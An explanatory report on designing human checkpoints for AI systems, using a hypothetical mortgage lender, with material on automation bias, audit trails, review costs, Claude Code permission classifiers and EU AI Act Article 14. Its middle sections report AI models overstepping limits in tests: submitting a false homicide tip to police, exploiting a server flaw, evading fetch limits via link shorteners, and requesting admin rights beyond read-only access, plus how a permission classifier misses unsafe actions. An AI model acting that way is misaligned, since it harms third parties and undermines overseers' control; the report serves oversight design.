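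Berger and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the person and the AI decide separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The second person tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, and sided with the first person only 47% of the time when the first person was right, compared with 71% of the time for the AI when it was right.

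The lender has to care about both kinds of result. Suppose its officers, working alone, would reach the right decision in 90% of cases, whether or not the AI's draft is correct. Applying the rates that Berger and colleagues measured to a day's 500 applications gives this:

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts stopped, of 10 | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the draft | 0 | 10 |
| Officer decides, then sees the draft | About 7 | About 35 |
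| Officer and AI decide separately, second officer breaks ties | About 4 | About 20 |

The officers introduced most of the wrong decisions in the second and third rows. They make 49 mistakes a day on applications that the AI system got right, and too few of these mistakes are corrected afterwards. The table exaggerates the problem, because the AI systems in the pooled datasets were right only 77% of the time, and officers working with a system that is right 98% of the time would probably accept more of its corrections. Still, a lender that counts only the wrong drafts its officers stop could raise its catch rate while making its decisions worse.

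The third arrangement also needs a second officer for about 58 of the 500 cases. In the pooled datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases.

Giving reviewers the AI's reasons is a poor way to help them judge for themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The court assistant may have done better because its quotations from the case file gave students something to check the recommendation against, whereas an explanation is only more text from the same system.

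### The cost of disagreeing

Approving a draft usually takes one click, while changing it may mean filling in a form, writing a reason or explaining the delay to a manager. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

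If the lender asks for a reason only when an officer changes a draft, the form discourages changes. The lender could instead ask every officer to select the document that supports their decision, whether or not they change the draft, and collect the longer explanation later in the day. The experiment directly supports making corrections easier, but nobody seems to have measured how much this would help in a bank.

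Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Smith may not find out about the bad approval until the borrower misses a payment, perhaps years later. Telling officers each month which of their decisions proved wrong would address that complaint, but the study didn't test it.

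### Why the results differ so much

The results vary partly because researchers count different things. Anthropic's 13.6% is a share of dangerous commands. The 7% in the tumour study is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts stopped 93% of the AI's errors. The physician trials report scores for the quality of a diagnosis, which can't be used to calculate a catch rate. People also make mistakes that don't come from following the AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right only 62.5% of the time even when the AI's suggestion was right, and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

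The remaining differences are real. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a reviewer finds an error depends on how detectable it is, how capable the reviewer is and how well the available interventions work. The table compares four studies on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Study | How common errors were | What reviewers had to go on | Result |
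|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | The command's text; no warning | Stopped 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About one command in three | The command and recent history; a warning | Stopped about 66% |
| Worledge and colleagues | AI wrong on 2% to 13% of judgments, depending on the requirement | Quotations, the full file and a checklist | Caught most |
| Berger and colleagues | AI wrong in 23% of cases | Their own earlier judgment | Kept a correct answer 80% of the time |

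The law students are the most useful comparison for the lender, because they did well even though errors were fairly rare. They had the evidence in front of them and a specific question to answer about each requirement, while Anthropic's testers had to decide whether a command was acceptable in general, in the middle of other work. This suggests that task design can partly make up for errors being rare, but each student reviewed only twelve cases in one evening, while an officer reviews a hundred a day.

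Smith's checkpoint had most of the features that go with low catch rates: rare errors, a long queue, no income figure on the screen and a recommendation that appeared before Smith had formed a view. If the officers stopped 13.6% of the month's 200 wrong drafts, 173 would reach applicants. If they stopped 66%, as the game players did, 68 would. The lender cannot learn its own officers' catch rate from other people's experiments, and the rate may fall outside this range. To measure it, the lender would have to test the officers with drafts it knows to be wrong.

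## Human checkpoints before release

J. Smith saw "Affordability: pass" with no income beside it on a screen that people at the software company had designed and approved for sale. Smith's mistake affected one borrower, but the screen affects every application at every lender that uses the product. Someone who rejected the screen before release would have prevented far more errors than a careful loan officer could.

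People who approve data, models and releases also work under better conditions than Smith did. They see a few cases a year and have days to consider each one. But they often have colleagues waiting to start work, a launch date that customers know about and sometimes a bonus that depends on meeting it.

### Six decisions

The table follows the lender's product from its data to the changes made after release.

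| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | What they can refuse | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the data | Data owner and privacy officer, software company | Sources, licences, filtering, groups with few cases | A source, or a particular use of it | Data version, permitted use, approver |
| Choose a base model | Product owner and security staff, software company | Developer's documents, trial results, contract | A model whose developer can replace it without notice | Exact version, supplier, intended and excluded uses |
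| Start training | Head of development and security staff, software company | Approved data, training plan, protection of the finished model | The run, or its size | Data and code versions, settings, approver |
| Accept the test results | A tester outside the development team | Results and a list of what nobody tested | Incomplete or outdated tests | Test set version, results, known limits |
| Release | Software company for sale, lender for use | Accepted tests, plan for withdrawing the product | The release, or some branches or applicants | Scope, conditions, who can withdraw it |
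| Change a prompt, tool or document source | Owner of the released system and a second person | Comparison of outputs before and after | The change | Both versions, reason, approver |

A refusal causes the least extra work at the top of the table. Suppose 10% of applicants are self-employed, but only 1% of the training cases are. Before training, the data owner can hold the data back until the company has collected more cases from self-employed applicants. After release, the company has to collect those cases, retrain the model and test it again while lenders keep using the faulty version.

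The *base model* is the general-purpose model a company builds its product on. Ojewale and colleagues regard choosing one as a commitment, because the product inherits the model's limitations and the developer's contract terms. They want the company to record the exact version, the documents it relied on and the name of the person who will own the finished system. If the contract lets the developer replace the model with a month's notice, the company is partly approving a model that nobody has tested yet.

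Release approvals need a defined scope. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a health system approves a limited trial in adult primary care of an AI assistant that drafts visit notes. Months later its safety office finds delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, the office needs to know who approved the expansion beyond the first group of doctors and on what evidence, because the original approval covered only the trial.

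### Stopping a training run before it starts

The software company adapts its base model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a fairly small set of mortgage cases. If the result is poor, the company can discard it. At the largest AI developers, the main training run, called *pretraining*, produces a model that thieves might want to steal and that could cause harm inside the company before release, so a checkpoint at release comes too late for those risks.

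In November 2026, Anthropic postponed such a run, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copied them could run) and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No safety incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The plan included moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

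*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company can refuse to start a run even when waiting could cause it to fall behind competitors. But the paragraph doesn't give a measurable threshold or name anyone who must sign off before the run can begin. Anthropic set the standard for itself and could relax it in January. A firmer checkpoint would have a written pass mark, agreed before anyone knows the results, and an approver from outside the training team.

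### Tests that reach the real world

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up sighting. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

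Two days after that, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

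According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions for the Philadelphia test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A second person reading the plan beforehand might have asked what else a model can do on a live web page. They could also have insisted on a list of permitted actions, since a list of prohibitions fails whenever its writer forgets an action that should be prohibited.

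The police could check Anthropic's account against their own record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission among the website's tips, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases "identified to date" as minimal, so the judgment depends on how well the company has searched. It can search again only if it keeps transcripts of its tests. Transcripts also help explain incidents. While studying a more serious set of incidents, from its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger hints that the systems under attack were real. Its model Claude Mythos 5 still kept attacking, and the company published the transcript so other researchers could examine it.

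Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during tests and checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the Philadelphia test gave the model internet access on purpose. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

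The lender could have a similar but smaller accident. If it tests a new version of the product while the test system is still connected to the real mailing contractor, applicants may receive refusal letters that nobody meant to send. So someone should approve the test plan as well as the test results. The plan should list the systems the test can reach, name the person who will watch the test and can stop it, and state where the lender will keep the log.

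### When a small change needs a full approval

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt template, tools and documents. The lender can change the prompt template, tools or documents without changing the model.

Suppose an employee uploads a discussion draft of new lending rules to the folder where the AI system looks up the current ones. The draft raises the limit on the monthly instalment from 35% to 40% of income, and the system starts using the new limit. If 4% of applicants fall between the two limits and meet every other rule, the system will draft 400 wrong approvals a month, twice the 200 wrong drafts of all kinds it produced before. No one has retrained or replaced the model, and the employee is unlikely to think of the upload as a release.

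For this reason, Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to give version numbers to prompts, tool definitions, safety policies and searchable document collections, and to record who changed each one and when. Similarly, Statement 4 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end. The methods it lists include recording who made a modification, under what authority and why.

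Even a small change in wording can affect an AI system's recommendations. If a developer shortens "monthly income" to "income" to tidy up the template, the system may read a yearly figure as a monthly one. To avoid wasting time by sending every corrected typo to the head of credit risk, the lender could run 500 past applications through the old and new configurations and have a person examine each one for which the recommendation differs. If none differs, the template's owner and one colleague can approve the change. Otherwise, it goes to whoever approved the release. Some AI systems give different answers to the same case, so the lender should also run the old configuration twice to see how many recommendations change by chance.

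The draft rules would change about 20 of the 500 cases, which a reviewer would easily notice. A rarer fault that affects one application in a thousand has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of the 500, so the comparison cannot replace monitoring after the change.

### Approvals, waivers and attestations

All six decisions can go into one log. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that puts technical events and human decisions in a single sequence. Software writes the technical entries, such as the start of fine-tuning, the results of an evaluation or a change of configuration. People write three kinds of entry:

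- An *approval* authorises something, such as using a data set, deploying a model version or extending a trial to more users.
- A *waiver* permits a departure from a standard control, under stated conditions or until a stated date.
- An *attestation* is a person's statement that something is true, for example that the tests are complete or that a licence covers the data.

Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason or statement, the versions it applies to, any limits and the supporting documents. Keeping approvals and attestations separate is useful when something goes wrong. If the head of testing wrongly attests that the tests are complete, the approver may have made a reasonable decision based on false information. If the attestation mentioned the missing tests, the approver would have to explain why they approved the release anyway.

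The proposed system has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of code attached to training, deployment and monitoring software produce the technical entries, and a form collects the human ones. The *store* layer keeps the entries in a log that programs can add to but not edit, with a hash chain to expose changes. In the *use* layer, auditors check the chain, select the entries for one system and compare two versions of that system.

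Every entry has identifiers for the model, the data set and the deployment, so an auditor can trace a product back through its tests to its training data. When different companies carry out those steps, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company share a signed reference to its entry and a few harmless details, such as the version number and a hash of the model. The lender could then confirm that it uses the version the software company approved, without seeing that company's training data.

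The common format also lets an organisation write rules that a program can check. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that no deployment may be completed without an earlier approval "in scope". An approval for two pilot branches, for instance, would not allow deployment in every branch.

### A waiver that expires

The lender's log for the product that Smith used might contain these entries.

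| Date (2026) | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Attestation | Head of testing: tests complete for product 5.2 with template 14, except that only 60 of the required 300 self-employed cases were available |
| 3 February | Waiver | Head of credit risk: the system may draft decisions for self-employed applicants if two officers review each draft; expires 30 April |
| 4 February | Approval | Head of credit risk: product 5.2 with template 14, all branches |
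| 9 February | Deployment | Product 5.2 with template 14, all branches |
| 12 May | Configuration change | Template 15, all branches |

The February deployment follows the rule, but no approval covers the May change, because the February approval is for template 14. A program would detect this only if the lender extended the rule to configuration changes, since the example by Ojewale and colleagues covers only completed deployments.

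The waiver is easier to overlook. It runs out on 30 April, and if the software keeps running, the log gets no new entry that day, so a rule that checks deployments won't catch the expiry. The lender needs a program that searches for expired waivers every day, and it needs to decide in advance what happens when the program finds one. The sensible default here is to stop the system from drafting decisions for self-employed applicants until someone has run the 240 missing tests.

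That default takes much more staff time. With 50 self-employed applicants a day, two four-minute reviews of each draft take less than seven hours in total. If a full assessment without a draft takes half an hour, assessing the same applicants takes 25 hours, and the lender needs nearly three more officers. A manager who sees this coming on 29 April will want to extend the waiver. The extension should be a new entry with its own reason, signed by someone more senior. Otherwise, a temporary exception will become the lender's normal practice without anyone noticing.

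### What the prototype shows

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that organisations could build such a trail. A developer attaches it to an existing training program with a few lines of code, and it records settings and results during training. A second component records metadata about requests to the running system. Managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool that prompts them for the required details. One function checks the hash chain and reports the first mismatch.

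The library shows that the recording takes little programming. It implements only part of the design, and its checking function looks only for altered entries, so an auditor still has to search for missing approvals. The command-line tool takes the name of the decision's owner as input. The lender would need to link that name to a personal sign-in to prevent one employee from approving in another's name.

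The larger gap is that no auditor has used the library in a study. Ojewale and colleagues call for research into how developers, auditors and regulators use such records, and for field experiments on whether keeping them changes behaviour. They also warn that a trail records the order of events but not their causes. If the lender changed its template on Monday and complaints rose on Wednesday, the change would be a good place for an investigator to start, but a new branch or a misprinted letter might have caused the rise.

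### Who may approve

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no single person can complete it unchecked. Suppose the lender's head of digital products gets a bonus if the drafting system is running in every branch by the end of March. This person probably knows the product best and should present the case for releasing it, but someone else should sign the approval. Neither the signatory's pay nor their manager's should depend on the launch date.

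Someone other than the person who made a change should approve it, even when the change is small and no bonus is involved, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The deployment software can enforce this by rejecting an approval from the account that made the change.

Separation also creates problems. An approver from another department may understand the product less well and depend on evidence that the product team has selected. The approver could choose some of the test cases to reduce this dependence. An approver who gets blamed for bad releases but no credit for good ones also has a reason to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, so refusals, like waivers, should come with written reasons. In a software company with six employees, everyone may benefit from the sale. Its customers then have to provide the second opinion, so the lender has good reason to run its own acceptance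 tests instead of relying on the supplier's.

A large developer can bring in outside evaluators. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and proposes that legislation on the most advanced AI systems include them. Embedded evaluators depend less than a visiting auditor on what the company chooses to show. But access alone doesn't let them stop a release, so someone inside the company still has to act on their findings.

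### Urgent fixes

Engineers often object that approvals delay safety fixes along with everything else. Suppose an officer notices that the AI system treats maternity pay as unemployment and recommends refusal. If approval takes the usual three working days, the lender makes 1,500 more decisions before the fix is released. If 1% of applicants are on maternity pay, 15 of them get a wrong draft because of the procedure meant to protect them.

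Urgent changes usually go through an emergency route, with the full review afterwards. This works best when the route treats stopping something differently from introducing something new. The lender could let any loan officer switch off drafting for the affected applicants at once, since the worst result is extra work. Returning to the previous template is nearly as safe if someone has tested it with the current model. New instructions are riskier because a developer in a hurry might fix the handling of maternity pay but break the handling of sick pay. Even in an emergency, a second person should read the new instructions and try them on a few past cases.

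The two people on call can record their decision as a waiver of the normal approval, valid for two working days. They should enter it before making the change. If nobody completes the full review before the waiver expires, the software should stop drafting for the affected applicants. It should not restore the old template automatically, because that would bring back the original fault.

Ojewale and colleagues list emergency fixes, and who authorised them, among the things a bank needs to trace after a complaint. The lender should also count these fixes. If 12 of the last 30 changes went through the emergency route, either the ordinary route is too slow or people are using the emergency route to avoid it. The reviewer can tell which by reading the reasons given for the 12 changes.

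## Human checkpoints in use and in monitoring

Once the product is running, the lender's officers face 500 drafts a day. Suppose the product also writes 2,000 routine letters a day, most of them asking applicants for a missing document. Nobody could read all of this carefully, so the lender has to decide which outputs a person must approve before they take effect, which a person can check later, and which can go out unread.

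### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a review saves on average with what it costs. A review pays when

p × d × L > r

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the catch rate, L is the loss avoided when a reviewer stops a wrong output, and r is the cost of one review. If an officer costs 45 an hour, a four-minute review costs 3.

| | Mortgage refusal | Routine letter |
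|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate (d) | 75% | 75% |
| Loss avoided (L) | 5,000 | 20 |
| Average saving per review (p × d × L) | 75 | 0.30 |
| Cost of a review (r) | 3 | 3 |

Reviewing a refusal saves 25 times its cost, while reviewing a letter saves only a tenth of its cost. At these error and catch rates, review breaks even when a mistake causes a loss of 200, so the lender doesn't need a precise figure for the harm of a wrong refusal, as long as it knows the harm is well above 200.

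The result for refusals doesn't depend on excellent reviewers either. If the officers stopped only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, each review would still save 13.60 on average. Even with a catch rate that low, it would be better to improve these reviews than to drop them.

The rule assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft. Suppose officers wrongly change 1% of the correct drafts, and each mistake costs 5,000. That adds an average loss of 49 per review (0.98 × 1% × 5,000), so the saving falls from 75 to 26. If they wrongly change 1.5%, the saving falls to almost zero.

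### What the rule leaves out

The chance of error is usually the least reliable number in the rule. If the lender counts only the errors its officers find, and they find 75% of them, it will measure a true rate of 2% as 1.5%. That wouldn't change either decision here, but the average can also hide large differences between groups. If five of the day's ten wrong drafts concern the 50 self-employed applicants, the error rate is 10% for them and about 1.1% for everyone else.

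The error rate can also rise suddenly. Reviewing routine letters is worthwhile only if more than 20% of them are wrong, but a badly edited template could easily push the rate above that. The lender could have someone read the first 50 letters after every change of template or model, and stop reviewing if all 50 are correct.

The rule also treats a hundred losses of 50 as equal to one loss of 5,000, and a loss the lender can repair as equal to one it can't. The lender can reverse a wrong refusal, but by then the seller may have sold the house to someone else. Where nobody can undo the harm, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, even if review saves little on average.

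Such a requirement need not cause many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that happened after them. The share may also be higher in mortgage lending than in software development, which accounted for almost half of the actions.

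Finally, the calculation depends on whose losses the lender counts. After a wrong refusal, the lender may lose a little interest while the applicant loses a home. A lender that counted only its own losses would check approvals carefully and refusals hardly at all. The GDPR limits this choice to some extent. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and where it permits them, it often gives the person a right to human intervention. The lender must respect that right even when the review would cost more than it saves.

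### The staffing sum

The 500 daily reviews take 33 hours and 20 minutes. If each of the five officers can review for seven hours a day, each has 20 minutes to spare, and one complicated file would use that up.

When half the staff are away in August, the remaining officers have two minutes per draft unless the queue grows. The lender should decide in advance to let it grow. Otherwise the officers will probably read faster and the catch rate will fall, without anyone approving the change.

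Reviewing the letters as well would take another 133 hours a day, or 19 more officers, and cost 6,000 to save 600. If the lender instead gave the letters to the same five officers, they would have 48 seconds for each output. The rule applies to one review at a time, so it doesn't account for the attention that a review not worth doing takes away from reviews that are.

### Four ways to place the check

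The lender doesn't have to choose between reading every output and reading none.

| Arrangement | Example at the lender | Staff time per day | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An officer approves every mortgage draft | 33 hours | Errors that officers overlook in a long queue |
| Approve a plan | A manager approves a letter template and the rules for who receives it | A few minutes, only when the plan changes | Mistakes in carrying it out, such as a letter to the wrong person |
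| Approve exceptions only | A program picks out 50 drafts, and an officer spends ten minutes on each | 8 hours | Every error the program does not recognise |
| Sample afterwards | A reviewer reassesses ten completed cases, at half an hour each | 5 hours | Everything outside the sample |

Reviewing only exceptions seems efficient. Suppose the 50 selected drafts contain six of the day's ten errors, and officers who spend ten minutes on each draft stop five of the six. Reviewing all 500 drafts for four minutes each would stop seven or eight errors. Reviewing only the selected drafts therefore stops about two-thirds as many errors in a quarter of the time.

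For mortgages, officers should still review the 450 drafts the program doesn't select. Four of them contain errors, a rate of about 0.9%, so at a catch rate of 75% each review saves about 33 on average and costs 3. The program is more useful for deciding how long officers spend on each draft. Giving the selected drafts ten minutes each and the others four would take only five hours a day more than the present arrangement.

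### Plans and single requests

Claude Code, the programming agent whose permission prompts Anthropic tested on 1,053 people, can present a plan for approval before it starts and can ask permission for a single command. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests.

These figures don't measure how often users catch problems. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and a careful user would approve nearly all single commands because most are harmless. But the figures suggest that people engage more with plans than with permission requests. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and concerns something the user already has an opinion about, while a permission request interrupts the work over a technical step.

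Many users avoided those requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 allowing some commands to run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. Loan officers usually can't switch off a checkpoint, but they can click through it without reviewing the case.

Someone or something still has to check an agent's actions even when a person has approved its plan, because the agent can depart from the plan or interpret it too broadly. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A reviewer who saw only "set up billing access" in a plan would have had no reason to object.

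### Automated approval

Anthropic gave most of that job to the classifier it had compared with the paid testers. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on three of its subscription plans used automated approval by default. By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started in that mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though some other configurations still start with manual approval.

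Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the system checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the developer can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything outside the folder, go to the classifier. Its quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

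If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This rule helps because nobody has to judge during the work whether the situation has become serious. But it counts only blocked actions, so if the classifier wrongly allows ten dangerous actions, the count stays at zero and the user gets no warning.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 11% of the commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, in which the system missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions on tasks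 that deliberately left unclear how far the user's permission extended.

The 81% is consistent with the lower figures because, as Ji and colleagues point out, ordinary work contains fewer such tasks, but it does show where automated approval is weak. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that such checkers do better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised.

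The lender could apply this to its own automatic checks. A program can reliably hold back a draft if the income stated in it differs from the figure in the loan system. It is much less reliable at determining whether an email saying "fine, go ahead with the Smith file" covers a loan above the usual limit, so that case should go to a person.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that users of Claude Code move from approving the agent's actions to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

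Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so part of the increase follows from the change in method. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively, which is plausible, but an interruption doesn't have to concern safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. People who stay with a product for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

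The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic used these findings to argue against rules requiring manual approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if customers let them run, but the evidence from its permission prompts supports the argument.

Having people watch an AI system instead of approving its actions suits programming better than lending, because a developer can often undo the last few minutes of work. A lender's refusal letter goes out immediately, so the lender would have to build in a delay for its officers to work this way. For example, it could hold all refusals until five o'clock so that an officer had time to stop one.

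### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act sets out what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
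- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For those systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

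The provider of a mortgage system could formally meet much of this list with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a button. Smith could have read the warning that morning and still approved the draft, because the screen showed no income to compare. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider doesn't control the workload in the lender's office.

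A provider also can't escape these duties by pointing to the officer, since a human in the loop doesn't change a system's classification under the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* of May 2026. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A software company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by selling the document reader, the affordability calculator and the drafting tool as three products and calling each one preparatory. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption.

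### Designing the officer's checkpoint

To stop an error like the one on 3 March, an officer needs information that does not come from the AI system's recommendation. Smith's screen should show the payslip beside the monthly income from the loan system, the instalment and the limit. It should display the recommendation only after Smith has entered a decision. Anthropic applied the same principle to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Including the explanations and the results of commands made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

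The *time* allowed for checking has to match the task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people who knew the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer that the system tended to grade too generously. The study recorded the impressions of four small groups, not how many errors they found, so it suggests designs but does not show that they work.

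To concentrate in this way, officers need *training* in how this product fails. A one-page list of known faults, with a real example of each, would have taught Smith that a draft stays on the screen after someone corrects the income, which a general course on AI would not have. The supplier should provide the first version of the list before release, and the lender should add to it every month.

*Authority to refuse* means that an officer can reject a draft without asking a manager, and that no manager can reverse the rejection alone. This authority also depends on how the lender treats officers who use it. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. A lender can test for this by checking whether the officers who reject the most drafts receive worse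 appraisals.

Adding a second officer doesn't necessarily help. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Two loan officers who review the same draft may each assume that the other has opened the payslip. The lender could have one officer verify the income and the other check the draft against the lending rules.

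Finally, the officers need *a stop that works*, and a button alone is not enough. If the lender switched the whole system off, the officers would have to do 500 full assessments a day at half an hour each, which is 250 hours of work. The five officers can work only 35 hours a day between them, so they would fall 430 applications behind every day. That backlog would put great pressure on anyone considering the button not to press it.

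A partial stop is easier to use. Suspending drafts only for the 50 self-employed applicants adds about 22 hours of work a day. The lender still has to find those hours, perhaps from staff in another department who have kept up their skills. It also has to define a safe state, in which unapproved drafts go back into the queue and the mailing contractor holds any letters it has not yet sent. Testing the stop twice a year on a quiet afternoon would show whether these arrangements work.

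### Monitoring by sample

Gaube and colleagues call the approval of individual drafts *real-time* oversight. They distinguish it from *systemic* oversight, in which someone looks at results over days or weeks and changes the system or how people use it, and from *compliance* oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. At the lender, the officers would do the first, a credit analyst the second, and a compliance officer the third.

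The analyst needs completed cases to examine. Suppose someone outside the lending department reassesses 200 randomly chosen decisions a month from the original documents, without seeing the AI draft. At half an hour each, this takes 100 hours. At a catch rate of 75%, 50 of the month's 10,000 decisions are still wrong, so a sample of 200 will contain one of them on average, and none in more than a third of months. A clean sample is therefore poor evidence that everything is fine, although sampling would quickly reveal a fault that affected 5% of decisions.

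To find rarer faults, the analyst should choose some cases deliberately. Good candidates are drafts that an officer approved in under a minute, cases where someone corrected a figure after the draft, and refusals in groups that were scarce in the training data. The lender should keep these results separate from the random sample, because an error rate of 8% among suspicious cases can't be used to estimate the rate among all 10,000.

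### Triggers, suspension and rollback

A finding is of little use if nobody knows who has to act on it. The lender can write down in advance which events require a response and who is allowed to start it.

| Trigger | First step | Who may take it | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drafts with the same fault in one day | Suspend drafts for the affected applicants | Any loan officer | Head of credit risk, by the next working day |
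| A decision takes effect without an officer's approval | Block further entries from the AI system into the loan system | Manager on duty | Compliance officer, the same day |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the approved version, or suspend all drafts | Manager on duty | Head of credit risk, after new tests |
| More than 70 refusals of self-employed applicants in a week, against a usual 50 | Reassess 20 of them | Credit analyst | Head of credit risk, within three days |
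| Officers change fewer than 100 drafts in a month, against a usual 150 | Find out whether the drafts have improved or the officers have stopped reading | Compliance officer | Head of lending, within two weeks |

Thresholds have to allow for chance. With 250 self-employed applicants a week and a normal refusal rate of 20%, there will usually be between 37 and 63 refusals a week. A threshold of 55 would raise false alarms every month or so, and the analyst would soon ignore them. A threshold of 70 would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss smaller rises in the refusal rate. The lender could detect those from monthly figures, but later.

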